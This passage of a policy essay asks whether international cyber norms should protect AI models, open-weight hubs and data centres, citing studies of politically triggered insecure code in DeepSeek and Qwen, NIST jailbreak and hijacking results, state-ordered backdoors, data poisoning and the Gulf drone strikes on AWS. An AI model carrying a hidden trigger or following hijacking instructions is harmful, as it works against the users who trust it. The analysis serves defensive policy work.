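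Governments may also find security reasons for blocking. Hershkovitz recommends that states treat model repositories as part of the national security attack surface, mainly to get states to demand better checks on where models come from. A government that wanted to keep out foreign models could use the same argument.

Sanctions are a practical concern because Hugging Face is an American company, so Washington could cut off a foreign country without hacking anything. GitHub, an American site that hosts much of the world's open-source code, restricted users in Iran, Syria and Crimea in July 2019 to comply with US sanctions. It restored full service in Iran in January 2021, after obtaining a licence. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule controlling exports of the most advanced models' weights. The rule exempted open weights, and the next administration withdrew it that May, before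 companies had to comply. In a passage on open models, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Washington had recently "debated a ban and declined it".

Such an order would be deliberate and might be severe for the people it named, but users elsewhere would notice nothing. It would become more general if it covered dozens of countries. The United States would still say it was regulating its own companies, and the UN norms are not meant to prohibit conduct that international law allows. A norm that treated sanctions as sabotage would probably lose American support without protecting anyone much better.

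The internet's naming system is better insulated from this kind of pressure. On 28 February 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's national domains. ICANN refused two days later, saying its job is to keep the system working for everyone. ICANN is in California and has to obey American law too, but its mission gives it a reason to resist taking sides, and many governments and companies have a stake in its neutrality. Hugging Face has no comparable duty to serve the whole world. A country that fears being cut off can copy the few thousand most popular models in advance, which would be far easier than persuading the American government to give up the power to cut off access.

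## DeepSeek and other open-weight models used across borders

A country that copies an open-weight model keeps it whatever happens to the publisher, but the copy also keeps any flaw the model had at release. Open weights therefore make it easier to satisfy the part of the Commission's norm on availability and harder to satisfy the part on integrity.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that competed with leading American ones. A week later it limited new sign-ups to its own service, blaming large-scale malicious attacks, but anyone who had already downloaded R1 could keep using it. To make such a model unavailable, an attacker would have to destroy copies in many countries. This protection is weaker for the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about 3 trillion parameters, which take up about three terabytes even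 at one byte each, so most of its users depend on a company that can afford to run it. But Lambert and Brand (2026) found in *The ATOM Report* that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of downloads, and many of these run on a good personal computer.

A flaw is much harder to remove. If DeepSeek discovered a backdoor in R1, it could publish a corrected version, but it could not fix the copies on other people's machines or the derivative models that other developers have made from R1.

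### How widely people use them

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in July 2025, and by March 2026 they led by 1.15 billion to 723 million. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total. DeepSeek had about 128 million by January, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had 11.7 million by late May. Downloads understate DeepSeek's importance, because people often use its large models through hosting services. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, DeepSeek handled 31 per cent of open-model traffic in January 2026.

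Qwen has grown quickly since then. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in the year to August, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion across all platforms. CCPIT describes that figure as a running total, but Fortune (2026) reported it as six months' downloads, so it is a poor basis for estimating growth.

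The number of derivatives is a better guide to how far a flaw could spread. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing every day. They are based on many different Qwen releases, so a flaw in one would reach only some of them. Many of the people affected would not know they were using a Chinese model. According to *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026), the American companies Cursor and Harvey have built coding and legal models on Kimi, and Airbnb uses Qwen in customer service.

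Some open-weight models now compete with leading closed ones. In October, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot promised to release the weights by 4 November, and Franzen expected the model to become the leading open-weight model once they were released.

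### When the developer's own government is the suspect

If a foreign state broke into Alibaba and altered Qwen before its release, that would clearly harm the model's integrity. The same change would be harder to classify if the Chinese government ordered Alibaba to make it, because nobody would have broken in and Alibaba would have published exactly what it meant to.

The definition of integrity does not settle the case, because the makers would expect the hidden behaviour and the users would not. The users' expectations should decide, because otherwise a state could corrupt any product made on its territory without harming the product's integrity. Back doors in commercial products were one of Broeders's original concerns. On this reading, whether a model's integrity has been harmed depends largely on what developers tell their users.

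Each new foreign user of a Chinese model gives China's government more reason to put a backdoor in it, but also more to lose if the backdoor is discovered. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which wide adoption of Chinese models helps developers improve them, which attracts more users. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes Xi Jinping's call in July to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". A proven backdoor would put that opportunity at risk. No one has publicly proved that one exists, and Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, writes that there has never been solid evidence to support American officials' fear of hidden backdoors.

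### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek's code

The best-known evidence of a hidden flaw is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran R1's published weights directly, so any filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the results. It gave the model 50 coding tasks, each with 121 versions of a sentence about the customer, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". It sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another AI model then scored the security of the code.

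Without added context, 19 per cent of R1's programs had serious security flaws. When R1 was told that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50 per cent, though it is about 43 per cent. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to less secure code. In 45 per cent of the Falun Gong cases, R1 refused to write any code, sometimes after planning the task in detail.

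CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that R1 learned negative associations with certain names while being trained to follow Chinese political rules, and that these associations affected its other work. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment.

Some of the difference could also come from the measurements. With 121 versions, a few would differ from the baseline by chance, and CrowdStrike does not describe a correction for this. In 91 per cent of 85 checked cases, the AI judge agreed with a human about whether the code was vulnerable. Its errors could create a false gap if it rated code for Tibetan customers more harshly. But chance alone is not a convincing explanation, because the significant results included several of the topics Beijing treats as most sensitive.

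Two later tests found similar results, though both come from companies with an interest in the result. The American defence contractor Booz Allen, which wants Washington to ban Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure, compared four of them with Anthropic's Claude in May 2026. Its *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130 per cent when the request came from a US government agency. Kimi K2.5 did not show the problem. The company says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose.

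In Luria's study, which the AI company Hirundo published in October, Qwen3-Coder built the same web service repeatedly for different customers. Hirundo then tested the finished apps by attacking them rather than relying on an AI judge. At least one attack succeeded against 70 per cent of the apps built for a US defence contractor and 59 per cent of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any user read everyone else's private data, compared with about a third of those for neutral customers.

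Hirundo then edited the weights to remove the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the three gaps it had highlighted disappeared. This supports CrowdStrike's suggestion that political training affects code. But *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), by the anoni.net community, points out that Hirundo publishes the repaired model and that no one else had replicated the result by 1 November. Hirundo tested one model on one task, which it chose from 11 because it showed the clearest gap. Hirundo acknowledges it cannot tell whether anyone created the gap deliberately.

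### Which flaws derivatives inherit

A developer who fine-tunes or compresses a model starts from its weights, so most of its behavior is likely to survive. In distillation, a developer trains a different model on the original's answers, and that model can learn only from what the answers contain. The evidence on whether biases survive distillation is mixed. CrowdStrike tested a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and found the same biases in the code it generated, often in a stronger form. Albergotti reports the opposite result from CTGT, an American company that trained a model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Asked about Uyghur detention camps, the original answered that there was no evidence of them, while the new model answered that China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

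These results do not necessarily conflict, because CrowdStrike measured the security of code and CTGT measured political answers. CTGT also designed its model for financial work and tested only one pair of models. It is unwise to assume that distillation removes or preserves a flaw.

Developers can deliberately reduce a model's censorship. Interpretic AI, which publishes modified models, asked Qwen3.8-27B 113 sensitive questions in Chinese, and another AI model judged 98 of the answers censored. After Interpretic edited the weights, the number fell to four. But *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) found that the original slant can still reappear in some modified versions of Qwen. People also knew that these models were censored and where to look for the censorship, but they would not know that a secret backdoor existed or where to find it.

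### The US government's evaluations

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports three results that bear on integrity:

- Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.
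- The same model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing its safeguards. The figure for the American models was 8 per cent.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives.

The first two results show weak security but are not evidence of state interference, since a developer may have spent less on defences. A later evaluation supports that distinction by showing that the weakness CAISI found in DeepSeek is not common to all Chinese models. In NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model.

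The third result is more relevant to state influence, but the rates were low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated 5 per cent of the narratives in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* used a larger set of questions that December, so its scores are not directly comparable. Kimi's answers matched about 7 per cent of the party's talking points in English and 26 per cent in Chinese.

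President Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in rivals' AI, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the DeepSeek results showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His department also promotes American AI. This interest is a reason to want independent tests, but it does not make CAISI's measurements wrong. CAISI's next report on DeepSeek, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (NIST, May 2026), was partly favourable. It found that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models but cheaper to use than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. It did not cover political content.

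Ozerov's test for the evaluation company Vals AI did cover it, and the results varied widely. GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. Most of the models, including American ones, answered more favourably in Chinese, but this tendency was much stronger in Chinese models. Several rarely refused a question and often endorsed official positions instead, a slant that users may not notice as they would a refusal.

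### Content rules in China and the United States

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. They require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. The government says the rules protect national security and the public interest, and also support the industry's development. They apply to services for the public in mainland China, and the anoni.net community found no provision about publishing weights. A developer therefore might not have to censor a model that it publishes only for foreigners, but companies commonly use the same model at home and abroad. R1's refusals came from its weights, so copies of the model run abroad also refused.

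The United States has political rules of its own. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that told federal agencies to buy only truthful and ideologically neutral language models. It described diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI. The stated reason was that ideological bias makes a model's output less accurate. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model sold to the government unless a user asks for them or can readily discover them. The order also said the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

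The Chinese rules are much more coercive than the American order, because a Chinese company must follow them to serve the public at home, while an American developer can decline government business and publish the model it prefers. But the American order could also affect foreign users if a company adjusts a model to win federal contracts and then sells the same model worldwide. Each government could describe the other's rules as political corruption of a shared model.

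### Backdoors, censorship and curation

A ban on states poisoning models should cover hidden backdoors, even when the developer cooperates. If a government ordered a company to make its model write insecure code for one foreign ministry and keep the change secret, other countries would download a tool that works against some of its users. They could not consent to the risk or take precautions.

Required censorship is different because people generally know that it exists and can dispute what the model says. CNAS (2026) makes the best case for including it in the norm, arguing that the spread of Chinese models embeds party ideology and security weaknesses in foreign systems "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". This is a sensible reason for governments to be careful about what they buy, but a norm against intentional damage is a poor remedy for something that can happen without anyone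 acting. To ban political slant, states would also have to agree on what a neutral answer is, and China and the United States do not. Norm E, on human rights, is a better basis for objecting to censorship.

The ban should cover some political instructions. If a state had a developer build a model that answered election questions fairly in tests but secretly favoured one candidate when voters in a particular country asked, that would be a backdoor. The secrecy and the trigger would distinguish it from ordinary censorship.

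Developers also shape models openly and without hostile intent in ways that users may dislike. Moonshot removed data about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training but kept general coding skills. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praises the company's frank account of how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits.

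This kind of curation can hurt defenders. Hugging Face's staff relied on an open-weight model to analyse the July intrusion, and a model with less knowledge of attacks might be less useful for that. It is also unclear how freely Moonshot chose, because a week earlier China had proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find vulnerabilities. Even if the state had required the change, it would not be poisoning, because Moonshot told users what it had removed and added nothing that works against them.

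| | Hidden backdoor, on the state's orders | Required censorship | Moonshot's curation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integrity harmed? | Yes, judged by what users expect | Disputed, since users know of it in outline | No |
| General? | Not if the trigger is narrow | Yes, but stronger in Chinese | It affects everyone who wants help with hacking |
| Substantial? | It could be | Rarely, for people who use the model for other work | Probably not |
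| Intended? | Yes | The censorship is, but perhaps not the insecure code | Yes |
| Should a ban cover it? | Yes | No | No |

A backdoor aimed at one ministry most deserves a ban, but it is the least likely to cause general harm, since censorship and curation reach far more people. A ban on poisoning would therefore need to be based on secrecy and harm to users, because a test of general harm would cover censorship and curation but miss the targeted backdoor.

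If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, the insecure code is a side effect of censorship that neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government intended. Both could have known about it since CrowdStrike published its results in November 2025. Even so, leaving the flaw in place would not breach the norm, which forbids states to "knowingly allow" damage only when someone causes it intentionally. It would look worse if a developer kept reproducing a known flaw in new models while denying it existed.

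Intent would be very hard to prove. A model's weights don't show why it learned a behavior, and a modest statistical gap like R1's is much easier to explain as an accident than a reliable trigger would be. Training records or an insider's account would be better evidence. According to CrowdStrike, Chinese law requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, so the Chinese government may be both the suspect and the government best placed to investigate. An article in Just Security proposes that the US government and American developers write standards for testing any model, whatever its origin, for backdoors, hijacking and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. A buyer such as a ministry could reject a model that fails the security tests without proving intent or deciding who was to blame.

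## Commercial AI services and the data centres that run them

A ministry that rents a closed model can test its answers but cannot inspect its weights, which stay on the company's servers. More than a billion people use AI, many of them through closed services such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Most people would probably notice the sudden loss of these services before that of other AI systems. Yet they fit the idea of a public core less well than shared datasets, hubs or open weights do, because competing companies sell them for profit and a user who loses one can often turn to another.

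### The case for including them

The argument for protection is that too much now depends on a few models. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports on a paper by the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation that describes AI as "interwoven with public and private services" and concentrated in a handful of foundation models. A single attack could therefore disrupt several sectors at once. For example, software developers use language models to write much of their code. If an intruder made one popular model write subtly insecure programs, the flaws would stay in those programs even after the company repaired the model.

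Private ownership is not an obstacle, since the Commission's core already includes commercial services and, since 2019, data centres.

Closed services also have an integrity problem that open-weight models mostly avoid. Subscribers have no copy of the model to keep or check, so they cannot tell whether the company or an intruder has altered it. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, said that someone had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation. Users noticed the change at once because it was so crude, and the company soon reversed it. A state would presumably make subtler changes that were harder to notice. Any change to a closed service, whether an intrusion or a repair, can reach every user immediately.

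### Rivals, protocols and profit

Networks can reach each other only if they follow the same routing rules. AI models don't depend on each other in this way, so Claude would still work if Gemini stopped working.

Common protocols for connecting AI models and agents are starting to appear. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives models a standard way to connect to outside tools and data, and other protocols let agents from different companies work together. At the workshop that Digital Watch summarised, Vint Cerf compared these efforts to those behind the internet's protocols, which he helped design. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation formed a group to develop shared standards for AI agents, with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Cloudflare among its members. If most agents come to rely on one such protocol, an attacker who corrupted its standard software could harm users of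 every model. The protocol would then be a better candidate for the core than any single model, although protecting it would not protect the models, just as protecting TCP/IP does not protect every website.

The objection to profit is weak on its own, because a ban on attacks gives a company no money. It becomes stronger if the company gains a special status without accepting duties in return. Alejandro Pisanty, a workshop participant, asked why OpenAI, Google or Meta would agree to limit themselves. They could accept a bargain like the one for large banks after 2008, for example by promising to tell customers promptly when someone has tampered with a model.

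ChatGPT is more open to the public than the single-company cables that the Commission excluded, since almost anyone can sign up. But OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China or Russia. Supporters of a norm protecting those services would be asking both governments to spare systems that the companies do not let their citizens use. This problem did not arise with DNS because it serves both countries too.

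### How quickly users switch

Accidental outages give some idea of how people would cope with an attack, but the companies publish error rates, not where their users went. On 4 June 2024 ChatGPT failed for several hours, and Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity had trouble the same morning. The news site TechCrunch speculated that people leaving ChatGPT may have overloaded the other two, which would mean many users switched within hours. In June 2025 a routine update to OpenAI's servers disrupted ChatGPT for much of a day.

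Switching to a rival AI service doesn't help if both services rely on the supplier that failed. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many people. A month earlier, a software fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia took Perplexity offline along with hundreds of other services. The largest AI companies also rent computing power from each other's owners and investors. Sabbah and Uziel note that Google supplies Anthropic with cloud services and chips, while Amazon supplies OpenAI with infrastructure for training. These shared suppliers resemble the internet's core more closely than the chatbots do, because their failure may disable competing chatbots at the same time.

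How long switching takes also depends on the user. Someone with a chat account can open a rival's website in a minute, and a programmer who sends requests through a service such as OpenRouter can choose another model by changing a setting. A hospital that has tested and approved one model for writing clinical notes should not replace it overnight. A company that has paid to fine-tune a closed model usually cannot take the weights with it, so it would have to repeat the fine-tuning elsewhere.

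A long outage at one of the largest providers would be harder for rivals to cover. Justin Copie, who runs an Amazon partner company, stressed in an interview for Haranas (2026), *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, that computing capacity is scarce, including the capacity to run models. Rivals can serve some of ChatGPT's users for an afternoon, but might not have enough chips to serve most of them for a month. Deliberately causing an outage that long could do general and substantial harm. No state is publicly known to have done so.

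### The drone strikes in the Gulf

The best-documented attack on this infrastructure was physical and used drones. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud provider, groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three availability zones. These zones are separate sites no more than 100 kilometres apart, so that one can take over if another fails. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes the IT professor Mike Chapple as saying that losing one data centre usually matters little, but losing several in the same zone might leave too little capacity for all the work.

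On 1 March 2026, within days of the first US and Israeli attacks on Iran in the war, Iranian drones directly hit two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near an AWS facility in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from firefighting caused further damage. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported on 3 March that AWS expected a prolonged recovery. Two of the three zones in the Emirates were significantly impaired, according to the AWS statement quoted in Securiti's *Major Service Disruption*.

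*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) lists failures in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the attacks, and Haranas reports that they cited Amazon's support for the US military.

The situation in Bahrain got worse over the following weeks. *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026), a log kept by Kong, a software company that rented space there, shows a service still running on fewer zones, then a rise in errors on 23 March, and by 2 April an outage with no date for recovery. In *Impaired Cluster Operations*, the database company MongoDB told customers that their systems in Bahrain were down and could not be moved or restored from backups held there. Customers in the Emirates could still move their systems, and MongoDB urged them to do so without waiting for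 repairs.

On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or in one of its zones in the Emirates. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports the company's explanation that damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones, which was more than its services were designed to withstand. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reports AWS's statement that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data that was still accessible. The company had an interest in presenting the recovery favourably, and it did not say how long the moves took.

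It is unclear whether any AI service failed, and neither Chan nor Kahn names a civilian one that did. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the US military runs the unclassified version of Claude on AWS but did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. A business that stored its only copy of a fine-tuned model in Bahrain would have lost it, but people using chatbots elsewhere probably noticed nothing. Chan describes the disruption as local and limited, unlike earlier software faults at AWS that caused outages around the world. Those faults affected many more people, but the drones did damage that AWS still could not repair after six months.

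### Drones, hacking and shared buildings

The Commission's norm could cover a drone strike on a data centre because it applies to any "activity" that damages the core, not only hacking. Its definition of the core includes cables, which are at least as vulnerable to ships' anchors as to cyberattacks. The UN's norm F is narrower because it concerns only "ICT activity", meaning the use of information and communications technology. A new norm from the Global Mechanism would probably have the same limit, since that forum deals with digital security.

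This would lead to odd results. Kahn cites a remark by Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment that knocking out some of a data centre's chillers could take it fully offline. The norm would apply if a state shut down the chillers by breaking into their control software, but not if it blew them up with a drone, even though customers would suffer the same outage and repairs after the drone strike might take longer. The law of armed conflict covers both methods in wartime, but it does not depend on whether the target belongs to a protected core. Governments should therefore not claim that an AI core would protect data centres in a war. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested that data centres in the Middle East might need missile defence.

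Military use of commercial clouds makes protection harder still, because a civilian site can lose its legal protection if armed forces use it. Kahn reports that the Pentagon's main cloud programme runs on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps. Customers of a commercial cloud often don't know who else uses the same data centre. Several news organisations reported that American forces had used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran.

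A norm protecting "civilian AI" would have to define what counts as civilian. Classifying services is more practical than classifying models or buildings, because hospitals and armed forces can use the same model and the same data centre. The norm would then protect a public chatbot but not a military system running on the same model. Another reason a rule designed for hacking would not transfer easily to air strikes is that an intruder can sometimes disable one customer's system without affecting the others, while a drone can't.

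Cloud companies could keep military work in separate buildings and announce which ones. This would protect their civilian customers, but it would give an enemy a list of targets, so armed forces are unlikely to agree. An Iranian news agency reported that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to learn how such centres supported the US military, and AWS declined to comment on the report.

The five questions give different answers for the strikes and for two hypothetical attacks on closed services:

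| | Hackers take one AI company offline for a day | The Gulf strikes | Spies secretly alter a leading closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public? | Yes, where the company offers the service | Partly: businesses serving the public relied on the sites, but armed forces may have too | Yes, where the company offers the service |
| Availability or integrity harmed? | Availability | Availability | Integrity |
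| General? | Yes, for that company's users | In the Gulf, but not worldwide | Yes, unless a narrow trigger limits it |
| Substantial? | Usually not, if users can switch | Yes, especially for those without copies elsewhere | It depends on what the altered model does |
| Intended? | Yes | Yes, though the stated reason was military | Yes |

The case for protecting AI services is most convincing for attacks that alter the model. People can see that a service is down and look for another, but they may go on trusting a corrupted one for months.

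### Protection as critical infrastructure

Governments already single out systems their societies cannot do without, and some now include data centres. Britain classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, lists data centre and cloud providers under digital infrastructure and requires them to manage security risks. Australia has included data storage and processing in its critical infrastructure law since 2021. These measures cover the buildings and cloud services on which AI runs but do not designate AI models as a separate category.

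The United States has not made AI one of its 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, treats AI mainly as a tool for defending infrastructure and does not classify AI systems or data centres as critical infrastructure. It directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including advanced models where appropriate, and sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws. Developers may choose to give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order does not allow this arrangement to be used to create a mandatory licence.

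A separate presidential memo that month came closer to protecting the systems themselves. It directs agencies to guard leading models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to go further and make AI its own sector, covering model weights, data centres, chips and the platforms that deliver models to users. Johnson explains that designation brings benefits such as threat intelligence, security software and help with incidents, often free. The objection to profit is stronger here, because taxpayers would help defend some of the world's richest companies.

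Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that leading models would one day be covered, either in a new sector or in an existing one such as information technology. But Hayden expected agencies to fight over who would be in charge and noted that the space and cloud industries had made similar requests.

Designation would bring closed services under norm F, which would give supporters of an AI core much of what they want for those services. Most developers of the leading closed models, and most of their computing capacity, are in the United States, so one American decision could protect services that people use in many countries. That decision would be much easier to obtain than a new international norm, and China and Russia have already accepted norm F.

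The protection would still have gaps. Norm F applies only to acts that international law already forbids. A country that relies on a model running in Virginia could class the service as critical at home, but it could not direct the defence of the American servers. If capacity ran short after an attack, the US government might put American customers first. An AI core would not solve these last two problems either, because it would restrain attackers but would not set rules for whom the company or its government should serve.

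A separate core would therefore add little to the protection that designation, backup sites and the freedom to switch already give to availability. Integrity is harder to protect, because a foreign customer of a closed service cannot inspect the model or keep an older copy. But states could ban secret tampering with other people's models without first deciding whether ChatGPT belongs to a public core.

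## The norms against tampering, and a draft ban on poisoning

Three existing texts deal with secret changes to digital products or data more directly than the public core norm does. None was written for AI, but each could support a ban on poisoning without anyone first having to decide which models belong to a protected core.

### What the texts protect

The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace included a norm against tampering in its *Norm Package Singapore* (2018). Under the norm, states and non-state actors should not "tamper with products and services in development and production", or allow others to, if this "may substantially impair the stability of cyberspace". The Commission reasoned that people reach the internet's core through commercial products, so tampering with those could do similar damage. Its examples include operating systems, routers, microchip designs and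 widely used consumer applications. Tampering can involve inserting a weakness or secretly removing a security feature, whether during design, manufacture or an update.

A foundation model fits this description fairly well, since training is part of its development. An attacker who alters a developer's dataset is clearly tampering with a product. It is harder to say whether an attacker who publishes a page containing a trigger and waits for a crawler is doing so. This inserts a weakness during development, as the Commission described, but the developer chose to collect the page, and a state could deny tampering with anything. Replacing a finished model on a hub amounts to issuing a false update, which the norm covers. Uploading a corrupted copy under a similar name doesn't change the original product, so the norm probably doesn't cover it.

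Norm I, the UN norm on supply chains, has the advantage that states have already accepted it. Under it, states should seek to prevent "harmful hidden functions", but it does not expressly cover their own use of such functions. In 2021 a UN group of experts named backdoors as an example and suggested that states consider national measures to prohibit them. The experts also suggested independent certification, and rules requiring vendors to build in security throughout a product's life.

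These are mostly rules for a state's own market. A government could follow all of them while its intelligence service planted a backdoor in a model that people use abroad. Other states could fairly call this hypocritical, but they would struggle to name a rule that the government had broken.

Norm I is probably better suited to improving defences than to restraining attackers. *A UN Effect* (Pawlak, 2026) found that the EU put positive commitments into practice more readily than prohibitions, partly because it could build those commitments into existing resilience work. A positive commitment might lead governments to test models for backdoors before buying them.

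In *Toward a Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data*, Maurer, Levite and Perkovich (2017) asked the G20 to prohibit any activity that "intentionally manipulates the integrity of financial institutions' data and algorithms". The ban would apply in war and peace and wherever the data is stored, so a bank's data would still be protected in rented cloud storage. States would also promise to respond promptly to another state's request for help in stopping such manipulation.

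The proposal concentrates on integrity because corrupted records can do more lasting harm than an outage. The Carnegie Endowment's *Protecting Financial Stability* quotes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, which warned that a slow corruption of accounts would be difficult to spot and would gradually infect the backups too. In a later paper on financial security, Maurer and Nelson called the corruption of records, algorithms and transactions the most worrying kind of incident and said that few technical solutions were available. AI developers face a similar problem, because a flaw in one model can pass into the models that others build from it.

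The comparison with finance is weaker when it comes to states' self-interest in holding back. Maurer and colleagues argued that states were already refraining from attacks on financial systems. The United States had reportedly decided against attacking Saddam Hussein's, and a review of incidents up to 2016 found little public evidence of states corrupting banks' data. An attack on a connected financial system can also hurt the attacker. In 1914 Britain used its position in world trade and finance against Germany, but gave up after three months because of the damage at home and among its allies. The risk of hurting itself is less of a deterrent for a state that relies mostly on its own AI models, but such a state would still have reason not to poison a shared web archive that its own developers may train on.

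### How much harm each text requires

The tampering norm's main advantage over the public core norm is the word "may". It lets the norm apply while a backdoor is still dormant, since the Commission noted that the time between inserting a weakness and activating it can vary. Someone still has to judge how much damage the backdoor could do.

Global Partners Digital's *Our submission to The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's Request* (2019) proposed deleting the condition about stability. The human rights group argued that nobody should ever tamper with products in development or production, and that the condition risked legitimising the creation of new weaknesses. The Commission kept the condition in its final report. Without it, the norm would apply equally to a backdoor in an obscure game and one in an operating system.

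Putting a backdoor in a model that hospitals and ministries in fifty countries rely on should meet the condition, even if the backdoor has only one target. The attacker cannot be sure that nobody else will find the trigger. If the backdoor became public, users in all fifty countries would have reason to stop trusting the model, and the Commission treated stability as dependent on trust.

Norm I sets no threshold beyond the word "harmful", and the financial-data proposal sets none either. Maurer and colleagues wanted to consider protecting every financial institution, because data corruption at even a minor one could set a precedent and spread fear. But five months later, in *Protecting Financial Data in Cyberspace*, Schmitt and Maurer (2017) reassured states that in armed conflict the ban would cover only attacks with "contagious effects likely to affect financial stability".

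Supporters of a ban on poisoning might feel the same pressure to reassure governments. If they limited the ban to contagious harm, it would not cover targeted backdoors, which attackers design to affect only some people.

### What is left to intelligence services

The Commission's exception for tampering with a few targeted devices was meant for work such as military espionage and criminal investigations. It does not cover tampering inside the public core or tampering that critically weakens trust in the internet worldwide. Global Partners Digital pointed out that the exception concerns devices people already own, while the norm concerns products that companies are still making. It wanted human rights law, including its tests of legality, necessity and proportionality, to govern any tampering with people's devices.

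Applied to AI, the exception would let an agency alter the copy of a model on one suspect's laptop, but not the version that everyone downloads, even if only the suspect would ever type the backdoor's trigger. The test is how much of the product line the agency changes, which is more useful for judging backdoors than how many people they harm.

Norm I does not mention espionage. The 2021 guidance refers to hidden functions that may compromise confidentiality, so a strict reader could apply it to backdoors built for spying. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, proposed an explicit rule that states refrain from operations that compromise commercial products, including those "intended for espionage that affect ICT products or services in general use". The group had also endorsed the Commission's tampering norm. Its members lose customers when governments spy through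 their products, so they have a commercial reason to want the stricter rule.

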